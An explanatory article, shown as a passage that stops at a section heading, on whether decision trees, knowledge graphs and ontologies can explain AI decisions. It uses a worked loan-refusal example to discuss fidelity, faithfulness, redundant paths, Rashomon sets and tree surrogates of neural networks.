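# Knowledge graphs, ontologies and decision trees as explanations of AI reasoning

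## What are these structures, and what would it mean for one to explain a decision?

Explainable artificial intelligence is research that tries to make the outputs of AI systems understandable to the people who build, use or are affected by them. One approach uses structures that a person can read. A decision tree sorts a case by a series of tests. A knowledge graph stores facts as links between named things. An ontology defines the terms of a subject, and the rules that hold among them, in formal logic. None of these is new. Knowledge graphs descend from the semantic networks of the 1960s, though their present name only became common after Google adopted it in 2012. In *Symbols and Neurons*, Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano (2026) reviewed 273 studies that use symbols to explain or constrain deep neural networks, and found that rule sets and decision trees were still the dominant form of explanation.

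### One refusal, three accounts

Suppose a bank refuses Ana a loan of €20,000. She earns €28,000 a year and started her present job, at a firm called Delmar Textiles, eight months ago.

Suppose the explanation comes from a decision tree:

```
Is yearly income at least €30,000?
├── yes: Do existing debts exceed half of income?
│        ├── yes: REFUSE
│        └── no:  GRANT
└── no:  Has the applicant held the job for two years?
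         ├── yes: GRANT
         └── no:  REFUSE   <- Ana
```

Every case starts at the top, the root, and each answer leads to the next test until the case reaches a result, a leaf. The tests and answers that lead Ana from root to leaf are her path: income under €30,000, less than two years in the job, refuse. A learning algorithm usually uses past loans to choose the tests that best separate good borrowers from bad (a common measure is information gain). The path also shows which facts played no part. Ana's debts did not matter because the debt test is on the other branch, but they would have mattered if she had earned €2,000 more.

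A knowledge graph would give a different account, as a list of facts:

- (Ana, has applied for, Loan 417)
- (Ana, works for, Delmar Textiles)
- (Delmar Textiles, is a subsidiary of, Delmar Group)
- (Delmar Group, has status, insolvent)

Each line is a triple of subject, relation and object. In a drawing of the graph, the subjects and objects are points and the relations are labelled arrows between them. *Comprehensible Artificial Intelligence on Knowledge Graphs* (Schramm, Wehner and Schmid, 2024) formally defines the graph as a subset of $V \times E \times V$, where $V$ is the set of entities and $E$ is the set of relations, though researchers still dispute the exact definition. Real knowledge graphs hold far more triples than this example, often from many sources. The explanation of the refusal is a chain through the graph, from Ana to her employer to its owner to the owner's insolvency.

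However, nothing in the graph makes that chain a reason to refuse. In *Knowledge Graphs*, Hogan, Blomqvist and colleagues (2020) distinguish simple statements, such as "Santiago is the capital of Chile", from quantified ones, such as "all capitals are cities". The links of a graph can express simple statements, but a statement about all capitals, or all applicants, requires rules or an ontology.

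An ontology for the bank might contain these axioms, as its individual statements are called:

1. A loan applicant is a person who has applied for a loan.
2. Every subsidiary of an insolvent company is an at-risk employer.
3. Everyone who works for an at-risk employer has insecure income.
4. No loan applicant with insecure income is eligible for a loan.

The refusal follows logically from the axioms and the facts in the graph. Axiom 2 makes Delmar Textiles an at-risk employer, axiom 3 gives Ana insecure income, axiom 1 makes her a loan applicant, and axiom 4 rules her out. The first axiom comes almost word for word from a small ontology of loans in *Using ontologies to enhance human understandability of global post-hoc explanations* (Confalonieri, Weyde and colleagues, 2021). The paper uses description logic, a family of logics built for writing such axioms. It writes the class of persons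 who have applied for a loan as Person ⊓ ∃hasApplied.Loan, which means everything that is a person and stands in the relation "has applied" to at least one loan.

An ontology records a convention. Hogan and colleagues point out that one ontology may define an event as having exactly one venue while another allows several, and neither is the correct one. "Insecure income" is also a convention, and a different bank could draw the line elsewhere. An ontology's language also affects how missing facts are interpreted. OWL, the standard web language for ontologies, makes an open-world assumption, meaning that an unrecorded fact may still be true. If the graph has no triple about Ana's savings, she may still have some. Under a closed-world assumption, she would count as having none.

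All three accounts read well, but they rest on different grounds, and no more than one of them may have anything to do with what the bank's computer did.

### Why a neural network gives no such account

Suppose the refusal in fact came from a trained neural network. Ana's details enter it as a list of numbers, $x$. Each unit in the first layer multiplies those numbers by its weights, adds up the products and a constant, and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum. The whole layer computes $\sigma(Wx + b)$, where $W$ contains the weights, $b$ contains the constants and $\sigma$ is the function. The next layer does the same to the results, with its own weights. The last layer outputs one number, say 0.31, and the bank refuses anyone who scores below 0.5.

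The network is hard to explain mainly because no step in its arithmetic corresponds to a reason, even though an engineer with access can print every weight and redo the calculation by hand. Stan and colleagues give three causes. What the network has learned is spread across many parameters, so no single weight stands for "insecure income". Its layers apply one nonlinear step after another, so the effect of an extra €2,000 of income depends on all the other information about Ana. A large network can also pick up correlations that predict the outcome but mean nothing to the people concerned, and one of these might involve her postcode.

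Secrecy can be a separate problem. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls a model a black box if it is too complicated for anyone to understand or if its owner keeps it proprietary. By that definition, even a five-line decision tree is a black box to Ana if the bank will not show it to her.

### Procedure, copy or vocabulary

What a claim of "explainability" amounts to depends on the role that the readable structure plays.

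The structure may be the decision procedure itself. If the bank's software runs the tree above, Ana's path is a record of the computation that led to her refusal. Such a model is called interpretable because a person can read its decision procedure directly, without a second model to explain it. Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions should rest on interpretable models because their explanations are faithful to what they compute.

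That holds only if the model is small and its inputs are understandable. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, argues that a deep decision tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network. A tree's total size can grow much faster than the length of any one path through it, so Ana might easily follow her own path through a tree that nobody at the bank could understand as a whole. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) limits the depth of its standard trees so that a person can inspect each one in full. A test such as "job stability score above 0.6" also explains little if the score comes from a neural network. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that needs checking. They give the example of attention, a mechanism in language models that assigns weights to words. Researchers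 had treated those weights as a built-in explanation, but later work cast doubt on this.

The structure may instead be a copy of another model. Suppose the network refuses Ana, and the bank then builds a tree to explain the decision. The bank feeds the network thousands of applications, records which ones it grants and refuses, and trains the tree on those decisions instead of on who repaid. The tree is then a surrogate model, a readable model trained to copy the outputs of an unreadable one. Its paths describe a pattern in the network's outputs, not how the network arrived at any of them.

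Or the structure may be a vocabulary in which people describe the other model. *On the Multiple Roles of Ontologies in Explainable AI* (Confalonieri and Guizzardi, 2023) describes a method that trains a small additional network for each concept in an ontology. Each small network takes the activity of some of the main network's inner layers as input and gives the probability that its concept is relevant to the case. Applied to Ana, such a method might show that the main network's inner activity matches the concept "person with insecure income". Unlike a surrogate, this method looks inside the main network. But a concept can be detectable in the network's activity without having influenced the refusal, so the match alone doesn't establish why Ana was refused.

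Copies and vocabularies both give post-hoc explanations, which a separate method produces after training for a model that nobody can read directly. A knowledge graph can serve in any of these roles. A program can decide by searching the graph for chains like Ana's, or a bank can attach an identical-looking chain to a decision that a network made on other grounds.

### How an explanation can be good in one way and bad in another

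The field has no settled vocabulary for the quality of explanations. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a review of 362 publications on evaluation metrics, notes that authors use words like interpretability, transparency and explainability inconsistently. Here we need to distinguish between fidelity, faithfulness and understandability.

Fidelity is the share of tested cases $x$ in which a surrogate gives the same output as the model it copies, or $g(x) = h(x)$ for a tree $g$ and a network $h$. Confalonieri and colleagues extracted trees from a small loan-approval network and measured an average fidelity of about 93%. For roughly 7 applicants in 100, the tree gives the opposite answer to the network. If Ana is one of them, her path through the tree ends in GRANT, and the bank has no explanation of her refusal. Rudin argues that with 90% agreement, a tenth of the explanations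 are wrong, and since nobody knows in advance which tenth, one cannot rely on the rest either.

Rudin thinks a better copy would not solve this, because an explanation that matched the original completely would make the original unnecessary. Perfect agreement is still possible in principle. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes surrogate methods that enforce $g(x) = h(x)$ for every possible case in a domain. This is a much stronger requirement than high agreement on a sample, and it can be hard to compute. Even when such a method succeeds, Rudin's conclusion holds, because the bank could run the tree instead of the original.

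Fidelity is also different from accuracy, which compares a model's output with the truth. *Faithful to What?* (2025) tested linear surrogates of neural networks on tasks that involved predicting a number. In several settings, the surrogates matched the networks closely but predicted the real outcome less accurately than the networks did, and in some cases less accurately than a linear model trained directly on the data. A tree that closely copies the bank's network may therefore still be poor at predicting who repays.

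An explanation is faithful to the extent that it describes what actually produced the output. High fidelity does not guarantee faithfulness. Suppose the network refused Ana because of her postcode, where incomes are mostly low. A surrogate tree without access to postcodes could reproduce nearly all the network's refusals by testing income. If Ana followed her path in the tree, found a job at €35,000 and applied again, the network would still refuse her. Rudin gives a real example of the same error, in which ProPublica journalists built a linear model of COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. Their model depended on race, and they concluded that COMPAS did too. But race correlates with age and criminal history, so a copy can use race to match a model that never uses it directly.

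Comparing the fidelity scores of two extracted trees does not show whether the network relied on a particular feature, such as credit history. Confalonieri and colleagues extracted loan trees using two methods, one standard and one that favours tests on the more general concepts of an ontology. Average fidelity was 92.73% for the standard trees and 92.63% for the ontology-guided ones. Yet the small ontology-guided tree tests gender first and leaves out credit history and education, because the ontology had no concepts for them.

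Recent work on language models finds a similar gap between agreement on answers and agreement on the grounds for them. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, asked whether one language model can stand in for another whose internals outsiders cannot inspect. They gave yes-or-no reading questions to eleven models, including GPT-4o and several versions of Llama, then removed one sentence at a time from each prompt and measured how far the model's leaning towards yes or no shifted. They scored agreement between pairs of models from 0 to 1, as the share of variation in one model that the other accounts for. The median was 0.718 for the models' leanings but only 0.451 for the effects of removing sentences. The gap narrows once the comparison takes the correct answer into account, and reverses where both models answer correctly, so part of the higher figure reflects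 agreement on the right answer. These stand-ins are large models that cannot be read the way a decision tree can, but a tree may also match a model's answers without relying on the same evidence.

Understandability is the degree to which a person can follow an explanation and use it correctly. Confalonieri and colleagues measured it by asking 63 volunteers to use the trees for tasks such as classifying an applicant, and recording how often and how quickly they answered correctly. The volunteers were more accurate and faster with the ontology-guided trees, though nothing suggests that those trees were closer to the network's own computation. An explanation can also be faithful without being understandable. A printout of every weight and sum behind Ana's 0.31 would be perfectly faithful but useless to her. Confalonieri and Guizzardi observe that trees, graphs and ontologies may themselves need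 explaining, so a readable format does not guarantee understanding.

### Two tests

Anyone who offers a tree, a graph or an ontology as an explanation of a decision therefore has to show both that it represents what the model did and that it helps people understand the decision and decide better.

The tests need separate evidence. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words in a text when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would learn to trust the highlighted words and would make better decisions, though the highlights reflect nothing about how the system reached its answers. So good results with users cannot establish that an explanation is faithful, and neither can asking people whether it looks right. If Ana's path included a test on the colour of her car, she could not tell, by Dembinsky and colleagues' argument,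 whether the copy was bad or the network itself was unreasonable. Evidence on whether explanations help people is also limited. Stan and colleagues found few studies with human subjects in their review.

An explanation can pass both tests and still leave something out. Suppose the bank does run the small tree, and Ana understands her path completely. She still does not know why the threshold is €30,000, what the bank hopes to achieve by setting it there, or whether it is fair to hold eight months in a job against her. Confalonieri and Guizzardi make a related complaint about the field as a whole, that its methods concentrate on how a system reaches a decision and often leave out why.

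## What does the path through a decision tree explain?

If the bank's software refused Ana by running the tree, her path is an accurate record of the computation. But the path can include tests that weren't needed for the result. It also doesn't explain why the bank uses this tree when a different one might fit its past loans equally well. Both problems arise from how algorithms build trees.

### How an algorithm grows a tree

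Suppose the bank has records of ten past loans:

| Borrowers | Income at least €30,000 | Two years in the job | Debts over half of income | Repaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 3 | yes | no | no | yes |
| 1 | yes | no | yes | no |
| 1 | no | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 | no | no | yes | no |
| 2 | no | no | no | no |

The algorithm first needs a test for the root, ideally one that separates the borrowers who repaid from those who did not. A common yardstick is entropy, which measures how mixed a group is:

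$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$$

Here $p_k$ is the share of the group with outcome $k$. Entropy is 1 when half the group repaid and 0 when everyone in it had the same outcome. Five of the ten borrowers repaid, so the entropy at the start is 1.

The income test puts five borrowers on each side. Four of the five higher earners repaid, and one of the five lower earners did. Each group's entropy is therefore $-(0.8 \log_2 0.8 + 0.2 \log_2 0.2)$, or about 0.72. The information gain of a test is the entropy before the split minus the average entropy of the groups after it, weighted by group size. For income that is 1 − 0.72 = 0.28.

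The job test separates two borrowers, both of whom repaid, from the other eight, of whom three repaid. Its gain is 1 − (0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 0.95) = 0.24. The debt test gains only 0.12. Income has the largest gain, so the algorithm splits on it first, then repeats the procedure separately within each group. Among the higher earners, the debt test separates the outcomes perfectly, and among the lower earners the job test does. This produces the same tree that led to Ana's refusal.

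CART, a widely used algorithm from 1984, works the same way but usually measures the mixture by Gini impurity, $1 - \sum_k p_k^2$. The income test lowers this impurity from 0.5 to 0.32.

Algorithms of this kind are called greedy because they take the best test available at each step and never go back. This is fast, but it can miss tests that are only useful together. Suppose borrowers repaid when exactly one of two conditions held and defaulted otherwise. If all four combinations were equally common, testing either condition alone would produce two groups in which half the borrowers repaid, so the gain would be zero. A greedy algorithm could therefore miss both tests, even though together they would predict every outcome.

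A tree can also grow too large. With enough tests, an algorithm can give almost every past borrower a separate leaf, so the tree fits the records perfectly but predicts new cases badly. The usual remedies are to limit the tree's depth, require a minimum number of cases per leaf, or grow a large tree and then prune its branches. CART decides how much to prune by cross-validation, which checks trees against data held back from training.

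### The search for the best small tree

Instead of growing a tree greedily, an algorithm can search for the best tree of a given depth. In *Search Strategies for Optimal Classification and Regression Trees*, van der Linden, van den Bos and Demirović (2026) define the optimal tree as the one that minimises

$$\sum_{(x,y)} \mathcal{L}(y, T(x)) + \lambda |T|$$

For a yes-or-no decision, the first term counts the cases that tree $T$ gets wrong. $|T|$ is the number of tests in the tree, and $\lambda$ is the penalty for each test. A larger $\lambda$ gives a smaller tree, so the penalty has much of the effect of pruning.

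Researchers have known since 1976 that this problem is NP-hard, which means no known algorithm solves every instance in time that grows only polynomially with its size. *ArborEnum* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of about $8.4 \times 10^{18}$ trees of depth four for just 20 yes-or-no features. The best algorithms avoid checking most of these trees because once a test has divided the cases, they can optimise the two sides separately. They also store solutions for groups of cases that recur, and drop any partial tree that provably can't beat the best one found so far.

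Greedy trees can in theory be arbitrarily larger than optimal ones, and van der Linden and colleagues report that in practice they are larger and less accurate. But searching for an optimal tree is still feasible only at shallow depths. Van der Linden and colleagues compared 18 search strategies with a limit of 15 minutes per run. At depth three, their program needed milliseconds for the smallest dataset and was 110 times faster than one earlier method. At larger depths, all the strategies ran out of time on almost every dataset, so the programs returned good trees without proof that no better ones exist.

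*Scaling Optimal Classification Trees via Adaptive Feature and Sample Reduction* (Tu and Fan, 2026) speeds up one solver by as much as 121 times by merging records that have identical values for the features under consideration. Merging doesn't affect the guarantee that the tree is optimal. The paper's method for larger problems also restricts the search to a changing shortlist of features, so its guarantee covers only trees that use those features.

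### Does the result need every test on the path?

A path through a decision tree can include tests that aren't needed to explain the result. Leo Breiman, one of the inventors of CART, gave trees an "A+" for interpretability, a grade that rests partly on the idea that a path is a short explanation. *On Explaining Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2020) gives a counterexample from a standard teaching dataset about whether to play tennis. A commercial package for optimal trees produced a tree with two tests. The tree predicts play if humidity is normal, but if humidity is high, it predicts play only if the sky is overcast. On a humid, overcast day, the path consists of "high humidity" and "overcast", but the overcast sky settles the result alone, because the tree would also predict play if humidity were normal.

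"Overcast" is a sufficient reason here. For a case $v$ and a model $\kappa$, a set $S$ of features is sufficient if

$$\forall x: \; (x_S = v_S) \rightarrow \kappa(x) = \kappa(v)$$

This means that every possible case that agrees with $v$ on the features in $S$ gets the same result as $v$. A sufficient reason is a set with this property that would lose it if any feature were removed. A case can have several sufficient reasons of different sizes.

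Better learning algorithms cannot get rid of the problem. Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, proved this with the function "at least one input is true":

$$f(x_1, \ldots, x_m) = x_1 \lor x_2 \lor \cdots \lor x_m$$

A bank might refuse anyone with at least one of $m$ warning signs. The proof assumes that the tree is right for every possible applicant and never tests something it has already settled. The root can test any of the signs. If that sign is present, the bank refuses the applicant and the branch ends in a leaf. If it is absent, the same problem remains with $m - 1$ signs, so the next node has to test another, and so on until all $m$ have been tested. The finished tree is a single chain, with $m$ paths that end in "true" (refuse) and one that ends in "false".

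When only the last input tested is true, the path contains all $m$ tests, with $m - 1$ answered "no" and the last answered "yes". The last answer alone guarantees the result, so the path is $m$ times as long as the sufficient reason. Changing the order of the tests only changes which input comes last.

The theorem doesn't establish how often this happens. If all combinations of inputs were equally common, half of all cases would leave the chain after one test and a quarter after two, so very few would travel the longest path. Izza and colleagues therefore also measured redundancy in real trees, counting a path as redundant if at least one feature on it is unnecessary:

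| Trees | Redundant paths |
|---|---|
| 24 trees printed in textbooks, surveys and papers | 11% to 80% per tree |
| 4 trees from algorithms for optimal sparse trees | 55% to 75% per tree |
| Trees learned with a commercial tool, depth 6 at most | 32.1% on average |
| Trees learned with ITI, an older greedy algorithm | 46.9% on average |

The four optimal trees have only five to nine paths each, so their percentages are based on few paths. Still, researchers designed these trees to be as readable as possible, and up to 60% of the features on a path were unnecessary. One path tested five features where two were enough. The averages for the learned trees come from 67 public datasets and are better evidence of how common the problem is, although redundancy varied widely and a few trees had no redundant paths. The excess can be extreme in deep trees. One path through a tree for thyroid data had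 40 tests, but five or six features were enough to determine the result.

Trimming a path is easy. The method of Izza and colleagues takes the features on the path one at a time, lets each vary freely, and checks whether the case could now reach a leaf with a different result. It keeps the feature if so and drops it if not. On the humid, overcast day, freeing humidity leads only to leaves labelled "play", so the method drops humidity. Freeing the sky as well could lead to "don't play", so it keeps "overcast". Trimming all the paths of a tree from the commercial tool took 0.06 seconds on average, compared with 70 seconds to learn the tree. The trimmed reason contains no unnecessary features, but it may not be the shortest one available, because finding the shortest is NP-hard.

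This procedure leaves Ana's path unchanged, because she might reach GRANT through the debt test if her income could vary, or directly if her time in the job could vary.

### Is a redundant path a bad explanation?

A defender of trees can rightly answer that a longer path is still true. The software did test humidity before it tested the sky condition, so an explanation that omits humidity leaves out part of the computation. For an engineer who wants to audit the software, the full path is the better record. Izza and colleagues object to trees because they assume that an interpretable model gives succinct explanations. Someone who only requires a faithful record can accept all their results and still give trees an A+ for interpretability.

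But part of that record is arbitrary. McTavish, Boner and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees*, point out that a tree combines a function with one order for evaluating it. For example, the rule "grant if $X_1$ and $X_2$ are both true" can be written as a tree that tests $X_1$ first or as one that tests $X_2$ first, and the two trees agree on every case. Yet when $X_1$ is false, the path through the first tree has one test, while the path through the second has two if $X_2$ is true. A standard measure rates $X_1$ twice as important as $X_2$ in one tree and half as important in the other. If $X_1$ is missing from an application and $X_2$ is false, the first tree can't be followed past its root, while the second correctly gives a refusal.

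Rudin, whose case for interpretable models appeared in the previous section, co-authored that paper. It proposes collecting all the paths that lead to the same result into one logical formula and simplifying it until nothing is redundant. The formula makes the same predictions as the tree but has no order of evaluation. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2025), in *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees*, replied that this simplification can take exponential time. They proved that much faster algorithms can find succinct reasons and decide whether two trees compute the same function. The two sides disagree about computation, but both accept that raw paths contain unnecessary tests.

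A more serious objection is that "every possible case" in the definition includes cases that cannot occur. *Logic-Based Explainability* (Marques-Silva, 2024) defines sufficiency over all combinations of feature values and, where probabilities are involved, treats every combination as equally likely. But real features are not independent. Suppose Ana owes €18,000, which is more than half of her €28,000 income. Then "less than two years in the job" and "debts over half of income" together form a second sufficient reason for her refusal, because with both fixed the tree leads to refusal at any income. This reason also covers an Ana who earns €45,000 and whose €18,000 of debt is still over half of her income, which is impossible.

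Despite this objection, redundant paths are still redundant. A set of features that fixes the result across all combinations also fixes it across the combinations that really occur, so a test that was unnecessary before is still unnecessary. Excluding impossible cases can only make more tests unnecessary. Izza and colleagues let users exclude such cases by adding rules such as "anyone under 5 is also under 8", and their method stays fast if the rules have a suitable logical form.

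The objection does weaken some of their other figures. For one lending dataset, they report that redundant paths cover 80% of the feature space. That is a share of all possible applicants, and the share of actual applicants could be quite different.

### What would have changed the result?

Ana may care less about why the bank refused her than about what would have led it to say yes. A contrastive explanation gives a smallest set of features that, if they changed, could change the result. In a tree, such explanations can be read off the leaves that give the other answer. Two paths in the bank's tree end in GRANT. One requires a low income and two years in the job, and Ana fails only the second condition. The other requires a high income and moderate debts, and with her €18,000 of debt she meets neither condition.

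So Ana has two contrastive explanations: her time in the job, or her income and debts together. Her path contains only income and time in the job. If she took the path as advice and found work at €32,000, the tree would refuse her again, because her €18,000 of debt is still more than half of that income. She would have to earn €36,000 or pay off some of the debt.

Every sufficient reason shares at least one feature with every contrastive explanation, since otherwise one could change the result without changing the features that are supposed to guarantee it. In a tree, there are at most as many contrastive explanations as paths to other results, so an algorithm can list them all quickly, but the number of sufficient reasons can grow exponentially.

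Both kinds of explanation concern the model's output, but readers can easily mistake them for facts about people. In *Improving the Validity of Decision Trees as Explanations*, Nemecek, Pevny and Marecek (2024) trained a small tree on data about American defendants scored by COMPAS. One path leads to the prediction that a defendant under 23 with up to three prior offences will reoffend within two years. The path fully explains the tree's prediction, but it would be an unreliable rule about young defendants, because the prediction was right only 60% of the time on new data.

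A tree's overall accuracy can hide such leaves. On another dataset, the least accurate leaf of a CART tree was right only 57.1% of the time on new data. Nemecek and colleagues then trained a tree to maximise the accuracy of its worst leaf, which raised the minimum to 86.5% with similar overall accuracy. A bank that shows applicants their paths could also report the accuracy of each leaf.

### Many trees fit the same data

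The bank's ten loans also show how fragile a tree can be. Suppose the borrower in the first row of the table turns out to have earned €29,000. With this one correction, the gain from the income test drops from 0.28 to 0.12. The job test still gains 0.24, so it moves to the root, and the greedy algorithm now grows a different tree:

```
Has the applicant held the job for two years?
├── yes: GRANT
└── no:  Is yearly income at least €30,000?
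         ├── no:  REFUSE   <- Ana
         └── yes: Do existing debts exceed half of income?
                  ├── yes: REFUSE
                  └── no:  GRANT
```

Both trees use three tests, and both classify all ten borrowers correctly with or without the correction. Both also reject Ana on the same two grounds. But they give different results for an applicant who earns €50,000, owes €30,000 and has held the same job for five years. The old tree rejects him because of his debts, while the new one approves the loan without testing them.

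The new tree also has a redundant path. An applicant with a good income, low debts and a new job gets the loan, and the first item on her path is "less than two years in the job". Her income and debts were enough, and her new job counted against her, but she might read the path and think the job helped.

With real data the number of alternatives is far larger. The models that perform almost as well as the best one are called the Rashomon set. McTavish and colleagues listed all trees up to depth three whose score (error rate plus a small penalty per leaf) was within 0.02 of the optimum. For COMPAS data on 6,907 people, they found about 12,800 trees on average. Many differed only in the order of their tests or in splits that did not affect the prediction. Removing these duplicates left about 2,100 trees with different decision rules. For a dataset on whether people accept coupons, it reduced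 the number of trees from 666 to 55.

Even these counts depend on how the researchers prepared the data. Most methods first reduce a number such as income to a few yes-or-no questions about whether it is above a threshold. In *ArborEnum*, Heile and colleagues list near-optimal trees for numerical features without this step, and find that coarse thresholds can hide many good trees and even important features.

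Having so many good trees is partly an advantage. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) describes a fast way to approximate the whole set, so that experts can pick a tree that agrees with what they know about the subject. But a bank could also pick the tree whose refusals are easiest to defend. Ana's path explains her result given the tree, but somebody's choice, or an accident of the data, explains why that tree was used. Even a proof that a tree is optimal may give little reason to prefer it, because it may beat thousands of others by a margin too small to matter.

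### When one tree becomes hundreds

Engineers often use this instability by combining many trees. In a random forest, each tree learns from a different random sample of the data, and the forest combines their predictions by vote. Gradient boosting adds trees one at a time, each fitted to the remaining errors, and sums their outputs. The combined model is usually more accurate than a single tree because many of the individual errors cancel out or get corrected.

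A forest has no single readable path that explains its decision. In a forest of 500 trees with six tests each, Ana's application would follow 500 paths and could go through 3,000 tests. Anyone could check one of these paths, but no single path would be the reason for the refusal, because the trees decide by vote. *An Overview of Recent Interpretability and Explainability Approaches for Tree-Based Ensembles* (2026) argues that size is only part of the problem, because ensemble methods deliberately make the trees differ from each other, which scatters the logic of a decision across the whole collection.

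How much accuracy the extra trees add depends on the data. On the COMPAS data, Nemecek and colleagues report an accuracy of just over 68% for a well-tuned boosted model and just under 67% for a single shallow CART tree. They came very close to the full boosted model's accuracy by using a shallow tree to sort the cases and a separate boosted model in each leaf to make the final prediction. When a leaf's boosted model agrees with the tree's own prediction, as it does in most cases, they count the path as a valid explanation. That is too generous by the standard of faithfulness, because the boosted model still makes the prediction.

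## Can a decision tree stand in for a neural network?

Suppose the bank keeps the neural network that scored Ana 0.31 and wants a tree that describes how the network decides. The simplest surrogate is an ordinary tree trained on the network's outputs for past applications. Schaaf, Huber and Maucher (2019), in *Enhancing Decision Tree based Interpretation of Deep Neural Networks through L1-Orthogonal Regularization*, report that this usually gives unsatisfactory fidelity. One difficulty is that every test divides the applications, so the tests near the leaves are based on only a few cases. But the network can also classify invented applications, so an algorithm can generate as many extra cases as it needs.

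### How Trepan copies a network

Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* describes Trepan, an algorithm they built on this idea in the mid-1990s. Trepan needs to run the network but doesn't need access to its weights. It first runs the network on all the training cases and replaces the real outcomes with the network's answers. The tree starts as a single leaf.

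Trepan then repeatedly picks a leaf to split. Ordinary algorithms usually finish one branch before starting the next, but Trepan goes first to the leaf $n$ where a split could improve fidelity most:

$$f(n) = \text{reach}(n) \times (1 - \text{fidelity}(n))$$

Reach is the share of all cases that arrive at a leaf. Suppose 40% of applicants reach one leaf, where the tree matches the network 90% of the time. That leaf's priority is 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04. Another leaf receives 10% of applicants, but the tree matches the network there only half the time. Its priority is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, so Trepan splits it first.

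If too few training cases reach the chosen leaf, Trepan generates more. It draws each feature's value at random from that feature's distribution in the training data, within the limits set by the tests on the path to that leaf. For example, at a leaf for applicants with low incomes and at least two years in the job, every generated applicant meets both conditions, but their debts vary. The network then classifies all the generated cases. In the experiments, Trepan used at least 1,000 cases to choose each test.

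It chooses the test by a variant of information gain, then tries to extend it into an "m-of-n" test, which is true when at least m of n conditions hold, such as "at least two of these: income of €30,000, two years in the job, debts under half of income". One such test can replace several ordinary ones. A new node stays a leaf if a statistical check indicates that the network gives nearly all cases there the same answer. The tree also stops growing when it reaches a size limit, which was 15 tests in the experiments.

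Craven and Shavlik compared Trepan's trees with the networks and with C4.5, a standard greedy algorithm trained on the real outcomes:

| Task | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | Trepan accuracy | Trepan fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| DNA promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| Congressional votes | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

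The copies were more accurate than the trees trained on the real outcomes in all four tasks, although the difference for promoters was not statistically significant. They also had fewer tests: for protein-coding DNA, the Trepan tree had 10 and the C4.5 tree had 155. Counting tests understates the size of Trepan's trees, however, because an m-of-n test lists several conditions. The Trepan tree for promoters had about twice as many conditions as the C4.5 tree.

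The networks were small, with at most 40 units in one hidden layer. Trepan also samples each feature separately, so it can generate a 19-year-old applicant who has held the same job for thirty years. Part of the tree may therefore describe how the network treats applicants who could not exist.

### Better samples and a guarantee

*Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (Bastani, Kim and Bastani, 2017) presents a method that generates more realistic cases by modelling the training data as a mixture of clusters and drawing new cases from them. If young applicants with short careers form one cluster and older applicants with long careers form another, the impossible 19-year-old becomes much rarer. Like Trepan, the method generates cases that satisfy the tests on the path to each leaf, which the paper calls active sampling. Its trees copied the original model more closely than CART's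 trees on all 12 combinations of task and model, though often by a small margin. For a neural network trained on breast cancer data, its tree scored 0.956 and CART's scored 0.949, where 1 is perfect.

Bastani and colleagues also proved that, as the number of generated cases grows, the extracted tree converges on the tree that the same greedy procedure would grow from unlimited data. That tree may still differ from the original model, which may be too complicated for any tree of that size. Convergence can also be slow. They extracted ten trees from one model of diabetes risk and compared them node by node. With 2,000 generated cases for choosing each test, an average of 52% of corresponding nodes matched. With 20,000 cases, the average was 67%.

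Ozaki, Confalonieri and colleagues (2024), in *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers*, wanted a guarantee about fidelity itself. The idea comes from learning theory. Suppose a tree disagrees with the network on more than a share $\varepsilon$ of all cases. The chance that it still agrees on all of $m$ random cases is less than $(1-\varepsilon)^m$. If the algorithm chooses among $|H|$ possible trees, the chance that any bad tree passes this check is at most $|H|(1-\varepsilon)^m$. That chance is no more than $\delta$ once

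$$m \geq \frac{1}{\varepsilon} \ln \frac{|H|}{\delta}$$

If there are a million possible trees and one matches the network on all 81 randomly drawn cases, the bank can be 90% confident that the tree's fidelity is at least 80%. Ozaki and colleagues adapt this reasoning to trees that disagree with the network on a few of the sampled cases. The guarantee covers only cases drawn in the same way as the sample, and there may be no small tree that fits the sample well enough.

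### Looking for gender bias in language models

Ozaki and colleagues applied their method to four language models of the BERT family, which date from 2018 and 2019 and predict a missing word in a sentence. Each test sentence gave a person's period of birth, birthplace and occupation, with a blank in place of the pronoun. The combinations of five periods, nine places and eight occupations made 360 sentences. They recorded whether each model rated "he" or "she" as more likely, and extracted trees from the answers.

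Occupation mattered most. The most frequent rule in the trees led from "nurse" to "she", followed by rules from "industrialist", "footballer" and "boxer" to "he". Trees with ten tests disagreed with the model on an average of about 3 to 20 sentences, depending on the model, so fidelity was between 94% and 99%.

The guarantee added little here. It was for only 80% fidelity with 90% confidence, and the algorithm drew 409 sentences, with repeats, from a set of 360. Running the models on every sentence would have been simpler, and the researchers did so to calculate the exact error.

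But the design avoids the problem of a surrogate that tests income when the network relies on postcode, because every occupation appears equally often with every period and place in the full set of 360 sentences. A test on "nurse" can't be a proxy for period or place, so the result is good evidence that the occupation itself changes the pronoun. It doesn't show how the model computes the pronoun, or what it would predict for other occupations or differently worded sentences.

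### A tree fitted around one case

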